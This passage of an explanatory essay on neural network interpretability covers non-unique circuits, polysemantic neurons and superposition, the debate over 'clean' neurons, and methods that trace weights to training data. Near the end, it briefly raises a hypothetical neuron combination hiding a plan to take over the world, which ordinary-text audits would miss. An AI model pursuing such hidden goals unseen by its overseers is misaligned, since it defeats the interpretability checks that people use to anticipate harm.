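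Studying activations instead of weights does not by itself avoid the problem. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) compared networks with one hidden layer by how similarly each network's hidden neurons respond to the two inputs in a pair. These similarities can change without changing the output, for example when a neuron has an outgoing weight of zero. Some networks that computed exactly the same function had almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity, while some that computed different functions had very similar patterns. The ambiguity grows with the number of spare neurons. Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the network with the smallest weights among those computing the same function has a unique pattern, in which each feature counts according to its contribution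 to the output.

### Many explanations of one trained network

Even when the weights are fixed, there may be more than one explanation of what they do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, a logical function that is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

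They looked for explanations in two ways. First, they removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each remaining neuron with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. Second, they started from a logical recipe for XOR and looked for neurons that, when overwritten, changed the output as changing the recipe's intermediate steps would. They tried only two recipes, but both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons.

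When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. The XOR network has only 18 connections, so its 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count as two. XOR also has just four input combinations (Méloux and colleagues added some noise), which makes it an easy test to pass. When they trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce it further. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten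 zeros from ones still had many valid circuits, with 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. But if a particular neuron computes logical AND under one interpretation and not under another, someone who wants to know whether it computes AND will not be satisfied.

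### Seventy-five circuits for two simple tasks each

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run the search repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model had to continue by copying the target.

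Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same but took the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and, for each set, ran an automatic search that deletes connections as long as the output hardly changes. This gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total. The connections in these circuits link whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, so each connection involves many weights.

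To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either. They also added the connections found in only one condition to the core that all five conditions shared. If the connections found only for rare words, for example, did something special for those words, they should help much less with common ones.

| Model | Overlap, same word band | Overlap, different bands | Help on other conditions, relative to own |
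|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

In the largest model, two searches on the same kind of words agreed on well under half of the connections, and using different kinds of words changed the overlap little. On new prompts from their own band, the circuits' accuracy was still 99 to 102 percent of the original. The connections that seemed specialised for one kind of word helped nearly as much with other words. Only 1 to 2 percent of these connections appeared in all three searches for their condition, compared with 57 to 82 percent of the connections in the shared core.

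The test can detect real differences. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt when given one cue and recall a memorised answer when given another. In the six models where removing parts confirmed that the two tasks used different routes, the connections specific to one route did not help with the other task. A smaller replication on Pythia using subject-verb agreement, again with 75 circuits, gave much the same result as the copying task.

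### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers also often present a group of neurons as the explanation of an answer. In an example from the company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from the correct "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a group needs. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which were small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

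Each question had two steps, as in "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question, in this case who the main character is. The answer here "flipped" if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
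| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two separate flipping subsets | 3 | 7 | 7 |

So the full group was rarely necessary, and for 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This could happen without two separate mechanisms, because the neurons' effects mostly added up and a flip only requires their sum to pass a threshold. Suppose "Scar" leads by just under 2 points and each of six neurons reduces the lead by 1. Any two neurons are enough, so the six can be split into three pairs that each flip the answer. If the lead is just under 5 points, a flip needs at least five of the six neurons, so any two subsets that cause one must overlap.

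The results fit this picture. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the correct answer had a small lead, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it had a large lead. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large leads after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory. Yavuz found the subsets by comparing scores for the two answers and did not check what text the model would generate with them.

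Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can seem to explain a model's answer when it doesn't. In a smaller Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the lead of the correct answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. The neurons were active at nearly the same level for every question, so although the model relied on them, there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

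### Is it one mechanism after all?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their many circuits are different samples of one mechanism. In the well-known description of copying in language models, some attention heads mark each word with the word before it, and others, called induction heads, use these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. The core shared by all five conditions contained between 85 and 100 percent of this mechanism. This core was not enough on its own, and in the largest model it kept only 14 percent of the circuits' accuracy. But adding the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the gap in all models with more than 70 million weights.

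They also swapped the models' internal states between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they made the swap late in the network, for example at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the state may contain little more than the answer, which could have the same form however the model found it.

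One result seems to contradict the conclusion. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of connections in the circuits for rarer words. The agreement task supports their explanation, because there the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the advantage was reversed in four of the five models.

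For copying, the case for one mechanism is fairly good, at least at the level of attention heads, but it does not extend to every task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of the same task can share few connections and reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on each other's examples, which suggests different mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports an even more extreme case, in a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Two subnetworks both solved it perfectly but shared only 4.1 percent of their connections, so a large shared core cannot explain why both work. The model may contain two independent routes, or the search may have assembled a working route that the intact model hardly uses.

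The choice of unit also affects how stable an explanation is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five language models from three families. Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it, because most contained largely the same blocks of neurons. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but changed from example to example.

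## Weights that serve several functions at once

Single weights are also hard to explain because each one usually serves several functions. Every training example changes every weight whose slope is not zero, so what the network learns from different examples ends up in the same weights. The result is a distributed representation, in which each thing the network learns is spread across many weights that also help to store other things.

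Unlike a redundant part, a weight in a distributed representation may have no stand-in, and losing it can damage many things at once.

### Two items in two weights

A memory with two weights is large enough to show the difference:

output = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

It should answer 4 to the input (1, 1), which we can call item A, and 2 to the input (1, −1), item B. The weights 3 and 1 achieve both, and each is a sum of two parts:

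| | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part for item A | 2 | 2 |
| Part for item B | 1 | −1 |
| Weight | 3 | 1 |

Setting w1 to zero changes the answer to A from 4 to 1 and the answer to B from 2 to −1. Setting w2 to zero changes both answers to 3. Both answers depend on both weights, and neither weight can compensate for the loss of the other.

### Which item caused the answer?

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew a radical conclusion from networks that store information this way. They started from everyday explanations of behaviour. Someone may have two reasons for going to the office, such as sending an e-mail and seeing an assistant, but go for only one of them. We normally assume there is a fact about which reason it was, which requires beliefs to be separate enough for one to cause the action without the other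 contributing.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output to judge whether each of 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", was true. A second network learned the same propositions and one more. Its weights differed throughout from those of the first network, and no identifiable part of it held the extra proposition. Every weight carried information about many propositions, and the network used all of this information together for every answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that it therefore makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works the same way, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them do not exist.

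Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, replied that the argument wrongly assumes all of the items stored in a set of weights are active whenever those weights are. They built a network as a counterexample, but the two-weight memory already shows the problem. When the input is item A, both weights contribute to the answer. The parts that store A add 2 + 2 = 4, while the parts that store B add 1 − 1 = 0.

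Subtracting each part in turn confirms this. Subtracting B's part from both weights leaves 2 and 2, and the answer to A is still 4. Subtracting A's part instead leaves 1 and −1, which changes the answer to A to 0 and leaves the answer to B at 2. So A passes the but-for test for the answer to A and B does not, although they share every weight. Both can also contribute to the same output. For the input (1, 0), the output is 3, of which A contributes 2 and B contributes 1.

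This reply is limited, because we could separate the items only by knowing what the memory had to store. The weights 3 and 1 would be just as consistent with one item that maps the first input to 3 and another that maps the second to 1. A network with a non-linear hidden layer need not be a sum of items, and one that has generalised from overlapping examples may contain nothing that corresponds to a single example. So it can make sense to ask which item caused an output, but the question may have no clear answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon were right that no one item accounts for the single weight of 3.

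### Three features in two dimensions

The two items do not disturb each other because their inputs are at right angles, and with two weights, at most two inputs can be at right angles to each other. Superposition lets a network represent more features by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. This overlap causes interference, in which one feature affects the reading of another.

Three features can share two neurons if their directions are evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart:

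- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. Feature A alone produces the activity (1, 0). The sums are then 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so the readings are exactly right. Combinations work less well:

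| Active features | Activity of the two neurons | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two of the three features are active together, each appears at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. How well this arrangement works therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each is active in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1 percent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 57 percent if each is active in half of the inputs. Superposition therefore suits rare features, and language has many of them.

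Packing more features into the same space makes errors more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay account from 2023, describes five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". This kind of error occurs when the five directions are evenly spaced. If the features on either side of an inactive one are both active, the inactive feature gets a reading of 0.62 and the active ones get only 0.19 each.

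### One weight in nine connections

These two neurons now feed two neurons in a second layer, which stores the features P, Q and R in the same three directions. We want A to activate P, B to activate Q, and C to activate R, each at strength 1. For simplicity, the neurons pass on negative numbers unchanged, and only the readings set them to zero. Two weights of 1 achieve this, one connecting the first neurons of the two layers and one connecting the second neurons, with weights of 0 on the two crossing connections.

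The weight between the first neurons looks simple, but it contributes to all nine pairs of features. Each contribution is the weight times the first number in both features' directions:

| | To P | To Q | To R |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| From C | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Three of these contributions (A to P, B to Q and C to R) are useful, and the other six are interference. Once the other weight's contribution is added, each unwanted connection has a strength of −0.5, which the readings cut to zero as long as only one feature is active.

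Training on one feature then disturbs the others. Suppose an example contains only A, its target for P is 1.2, and the learning rate is 1. The weight between the first neurons rises from 1 to 1.2, and no other weight changes. This corrects the error, but it also raises the effect of B on Q and of C on R to 1.05, although neither B nor C was in the example.

If the next example contains only B, with a target of 1 for Q, gradient descent removes the extra 0.05 by adjusting all four weights. The weight between the first neurons falls by 0.0125, which reduces A's effect on P to 1.1875. A log would show this weight rising by 0.2 and then falling slightly. The error in Q caused the fall, and A and P had nothing to do with it. The fall partly corrects a side effect of the previous step but also undoes some of what that step achieved.

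The size of the side effect follows from the overlaps between directions:

side effect on B → Q = change in A → P × overlap of A and B × overlap of P and Q

Here both overlaps are −0.5, so a quarter of the change spills over. In a large network the typical overlap may be much smaller, but the change could affect far more features.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Some neurons in language models respond almost only to French text, and others respond to half a dozen unrelated phrases. Researchers call the second kind polysemantic. Superposition is one possible explanation for this observed behavior, though people often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably.

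A network with as many neurons as features can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, if two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are at right angles, so the next layer can read each feature perfectly even when both are active.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer has missed what its inputs have in common. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper on circuits that helped make polysemantic neurons a central problem for the field, but he withdrew the usual interpretation of this evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

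### Cammarata's case for clean neurons

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues that the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. A second well-known example seemed to show a car feature stored among unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with that structure.

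Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. Cammarata reports that the small versions did not mix unrelated things, which suggests that superposition is not simply a result of networks running out of neurons.

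Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition. In this account, a neuron takes on more related jobs during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might take "iy" and "do it yourself" for an arbitrary mixture. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the debate, quotes another case from Cammarata's essay. A neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words.

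An update for one of a neuron's functions disturbs the others if they are unrelated, as in the example with A and B, but can help them if they are related. For example, what the network learns about "diy" carries over to "do it yourself". The formula for the side effect is the same in both cases, and whether we call the result interference or generalisation depends only on how the functions are related.

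### How many neurons have one job?

The most direct comparison is for GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 percent of them. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with current AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. But the tools and the criterion both changed. The 1.7 percent came from the most generous measure of an automated method, which is a different criterion from having one main meaning.

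For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, the essay gives a preliminary estimate:

| What the audit found | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2 to 4% |

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in this model can be positive or negative. Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result sound stronger than it is. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only about 81 percent of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and even those could have two unrelated functions, one for each sign. *I Can See Everything* points out that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable.

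Cammarata cautions that the numbers depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations that seemed unrelated occurred just before the word "boat", a pattern the tool did not detect because it processed only the preceding text.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the criterion too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he thinks that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

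The looseness is a problem because people are good at finding connections. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter sympathetic to the essay, gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy makes. The example is meant to show that a jumble can have a hidden order, but it shows equally well that an inventive observer could find an order in almost any jumble. A description therefore has to predict new cases before one can trust it.

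### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with Cammarata among its authors, ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Other models then used only the descriptions:

- They judged whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy when the alternative was random text.
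- They simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of a removed neuron repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.
- They wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, because a description such as "text about Colorado" would separate the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text even if it missed half of the neuron's functions. The second test is more informative because it measures whether the model can work with the predicted activations. About a quarter of the repairable damage remains unexplained in that test, and the result covers only strong activations.

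Tigges and colleagues justify the focus on strong activations by showing that neurons exert most of their influence through the highest and lowest 3 percent of their values. They also grouped each neuron's activations by the neurons that caused them and the neurons that used them. Most neurons had either one group or one that far outweighed the rest. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic, so the companion's claim is more modest than the essay's title. In their account, a neuron's important activations have few functions and a short description covers them, even if the neuron has more than one meaning.

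Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its blocks of neurons. On each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and zeroed the rest, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026) noted in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this left out a shared block that is always on. With that block counted, the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent, though ranking all active neurons together would require keeping only 12 percent.

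inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. These are the results for the families of ordinary models without experts:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
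| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to predict each token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increases, but the number of neurons needed still rises because the larger models have so many more. Even if each neuron is readable, a full account of how the largest Gemma model predicts one token could involve 286,000 of them.

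### Many inputs, one output

Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers look only at a neuron's inputs or also at its output. Most researchers studying polysemanticity examine what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also examined what the neuron then adds to the network's computation. In a transformer, a neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. It can therefore only add more or less of this vector, or subtract it if the activation is negative, however varied its inputs are.

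One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model towards "John", since the tool is John the Ripper. The automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

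Their work also bears on the argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so the model stores its facts in a distributed way. Because the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, distributed storage can be readable, although a single neuron holds only part of a fact.

The usual tool for untangling neurons before studying them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express a layer's activity in terms of a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse as these features, meaning that a computation needs as few of them. This weakens one reason for replacing neurons with learned features, but it doesn't show that every neuron has only one meaning.

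Nanda's other objection would remain even if most descriptions were accurate. The Hindustan Times reports the worry that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Such a rare combination would barely affect averages over ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description based on familiar text is least reliable.

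### From readable neurons to single weights

Suppose Cammarata is right and every neuron has a short, accurate description. In a network where neurons connect directly, these descriptions would explain much of what each weight does. A positive weight from a "Colorado" neuron to a "Denver" neuron would mean that mentions of Colorado make the model more likely to predict Denver.

But neurons in different layers of a transformer have no weight of their own between them. The first writes to the residual stream through its outgoing weights, and the second reads from the stream through its incoming weights. If we ignore the attention layers and the rescaling in between, the strength of the connection is a sum of products, one for each position in the stream. With three positions, it might look like this:

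| Position in the stream | Outgoing weight of "Colorado" | Incoming weight of "Denver" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | | 1 |

The connection as a whole has the expected sign, but the largest weight in the table works against it. The weight of 4 may be useful because of what other neurons write to position 2. The "Denver" neuron has only one incoming weight for that position and applies it to everything written there. Raising that weight from 4 to 4.1 would weaken the connection from "Colorado" to 0.9 and change the connections from the other neurons that write to the same position.

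In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and each of the 48 layers has 6,400 neurons. A connection between two neurons in different layers is a sum of 1,600 products, one for each dimension. A neuron in the last layer can receive signals from 300,800 neurons in earlier layers, and each of its incoming weights takes part in all of those connections. Each weight would therefore serve many functions even if every neuron it helps connect had only one.

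The output vectors of the 300,800 neurons must also overlap in the stream, because a space with 1,600 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 directions at right angles to each other. If the neurons are clean, this overlap may cause little trouble, because only some of them are active on any one token and later neurons can ignore weak signals. But whether or not the neurons are clean, connections still share weights, so an update that strengthens one connection will affect others.

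Readable neurons could help more with the history question, at least in outline. Snapshots saved during training can show that a neuron detected "iy" before it detected "diy", which is a meaningful description of how its thousands of weights changed together. This does not identify the texts that changed any one weight, or establish that the neuron would have developed differently without those texts.

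## Tracing a weight change back to the training data

Snapshots can show when a neuron took on a function, but answering the history question also requires knowing which training examples made its weights what they are. Training-opacity, the inability to identify those examples by inspection, can occur even in a network with two weights.

### Why order matters more than size

One way to look for the source of this opacity, used in the philosophy of science, is to take a model that people can follow, add one property of neural networks, and see whether the model becomes opaque.

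A model can be large and still have parameters that are easy to trace to the training data. In a classifier built from counted frequencies, anyone with the data can recount a single frequency without looking at the others, however many there are.

Training in small batches is enough, because each batch changes the weights from which the next one starts. Suppose both weights of the two-weight network start at 1, the input is always 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Example A has a target of 2 and example B has a target of 0. The two weights stay equal, and one step on each example takes them to these values:

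| Order | After the first example | After the second example |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.1 | 0.967 |
| B, then A | 0.9 | 1.007 |

The same two examples lower the weights in one order and raise them in the other. ID5R, an algorithm that builds decision trees one example at a time, avoids this problem because it always arrives at the same tree, whatever the order of the examples. The argument therefore applies only to methods without such a guarantee, such as gradient descent on networks with hidden layers.

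The argument relies partly on the fact that engineers usually discard the order of the training examples, but they can log it. Pythia's developers published theirs, and exact replay can recover the value of every weight at each step of training. The argument includes the concession that a recorded history is accessible, but that history is still very long. By the argument's count, a summary of a run has to cover at least m × n² interactions for m batches and n weights, or about 2 × 10²² for the Pythia model with 410 million weights.

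Even for two weights, a complete log does not contain the answer to the history question. In the first row of the table, the logged change from example A is an increase of 0.1 in w1. Without A, w1 would have ended at 0.9 instead of 0.967, so A raised its final value by only 0.067. The next step cancelled the other 0.033, because B lowers w1 by 0.133 if A came first and by 0.1 if it did not. Someone with the log can find this out by rerunning training without A, but not by inspecting the log alone. The argument therefore still holds, but experiments can provide the answer that the log lacks.

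### Which texts moved which neurons?

A small experiment from 2023 tested how much one can learn from a log alone. The researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and first recorded the weight changes for whole batches, but found no recognisable relationship between a batch's texts and the changes. They then recorded how much each text in a batch contributed to each weight's change. This second log took up about 882 gigabytes, even though it left out the weights that convert words into numbers and back.

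At each step the researchers kept the 1,000 largest weight changes, covering about 0.13 percent of the model, and looked for words that were unusually common in the texts that caused them. Many weights of one neuron had changed sharply on texts containing "war", and on some containing "church" or "storm". The researchers then set the neuron to zero. This changed the prediction in 130 of the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after. The neuron's activations alone had not shown any connection with the word.

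Results were weaker for other neurons. Zeroing a neuron linked to sport in the log changed only 18 of 130 predictions involving "season". Zeroing a neuron in the first layer changed predictions involving 330 words, eight of which had been identified from the log.

Zeroing also does not show that the first neuron's role came from the texts about war. The researchers did not retrain the model without those texts, so the role might have come from others.

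### Influence functions

Retraining without each example in turn would settle the matter, but for a training set of 50,000 images it would take 50,000 runs. Training data attribution tries to estimate the results without retraining. Influence functions, which come from statistics, do this in four steps:

1. Give each example an adjustable importance in the loss, where 1 means normal and 0 means absent.
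2. Assume that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, so the slopes from all the examples cancel.
3. Reduce one example's importance by a tiny amount. The slopes no longer cancel, and the minimum moves to where they do.
4. Extend this tiny movement in a straight line to estimate the effect of removing the example completely.

The result, for N examples, is

change in weights ≈ (1/N) × inverse of the curvature × slopes of the removed example's loss

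The formula includes the curvature because the same change in slope moves the minimum further when the loss curves gently than when it curves sharply. Suppose a model's only weight is the number it predicts for every example, and it is trained with half the squared error on the targets 1, 2 and 6. The best weight is their average, 3. The curvature is 1 and the slope for the third example is −3, so the formula predicts that removing that example will lower the weight by 1. The weight actually falls by 1.5, to the average of the other two targets. With a thousand examples instead of three, the formula would be off by a tenth of a percent.

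This calculation leaves out the order of the examples. The order doesn't matter if training always ends at the same minimum, but neural networks violate that assumption. They have many minima and many directions in which the loss is flat, and engineers often stop training before the weights settle. Their curvature is also a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is too large to invert for all but the smallest networks, so researchers use approximations.

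Researchers usually check data attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove a random part of the training data, retrain, and compare the new model's loss on a test example with the loss the method predicted. They repeat this for many random parts and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked the losses in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

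Wang, Nguyen and colleagues showed in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) that much of the error came from approximating the curvature. With a more accurate calculation, influence functions scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. For an image network, the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the usual approximation. So influence functions work moderately well on networks that violate their assumptions.

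### Differentiating through the whole run

Unrolled differentiation does not assume that training has settled. It treats the entire run as one long calculation and asks how its result would respond to a tiny change in an example's importance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write this as a rule that updates the response of every weight at each step:

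new response = old response, carried through the step + direct effect of the example, if it is in the batch

In the two-weight network, when A comes before B, A's direct effect on each weight is 0.1. The step on B then reduces w1's own shift to 0.088, and the shift in w2 makes that step lower w1 by a further 0.024. The estimated effect of A on w1 is therefore 0.064, close to the true effect of 0.067. The two differ because the method extrapolates linearly from a tiny change. Even with only two weights, tracing w1 back to one example requires keeping track of w2.

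This forward calculation gives the response of every weight to one example, so 50,000 examples would need 50,000 passes. The calculation can also start from a single number at the end of the run, such as the loss on a test image, and work backwards. One backward pass gives the effect of every training example on that number, much as backpropagation gives the slope for every weight.

A backward pass needs the weights and optimiser averages from every step, in reverse order. Storing every intermediate result would take terabytes even for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solved this with REPLAY, which stores some snapshots and recomputes the rest. For a run of 1,024 steps, one could save a snapshot at the start of each of 32 segments. One then reruns the last segment, keeps its 32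 states, works backwards through them, deletes them and moves to the segment before. This keeps at most 64 states in memory at a time, but each step has to be computed twice before it is differentiated. Longer runs can use segments within segments. REPLAY requires training to repeat exactly when it is rerun.

### How well MAGIC predicts

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses REPLAY to calculate exact influences and predict the effect of removing data. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so it predicts how one particular model would have turned out without the removed data. Earlier methods predicted how a newly trained model would behave on average.

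MAGIC was tested on three models. When random sets of 1 percent of the training images were removed, it scored 0.96 on a ResNet-9 image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, not just their order. Its accuracy fell as more data was removed, up to 20 percent, because the straight-line estimate becomes less accurate further from the original training set.

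For the classifier, the tests removed hundreds of images at once, so they do not directly confirm the estimated effect of any one image. Each of the method's predictions also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the classifier.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the number of backward passes by running each one on a weighted combination of test examples and estimating the individual influences from the results. Their methods also need one forward calculation per backward pass. They compared exact MAGIC with a cheaper method, SPELL, on 500 test examples, again removing 1 percent of the training data:

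| Backward passes | Method | Score, ResNet-9 | Score, language model with 92 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |

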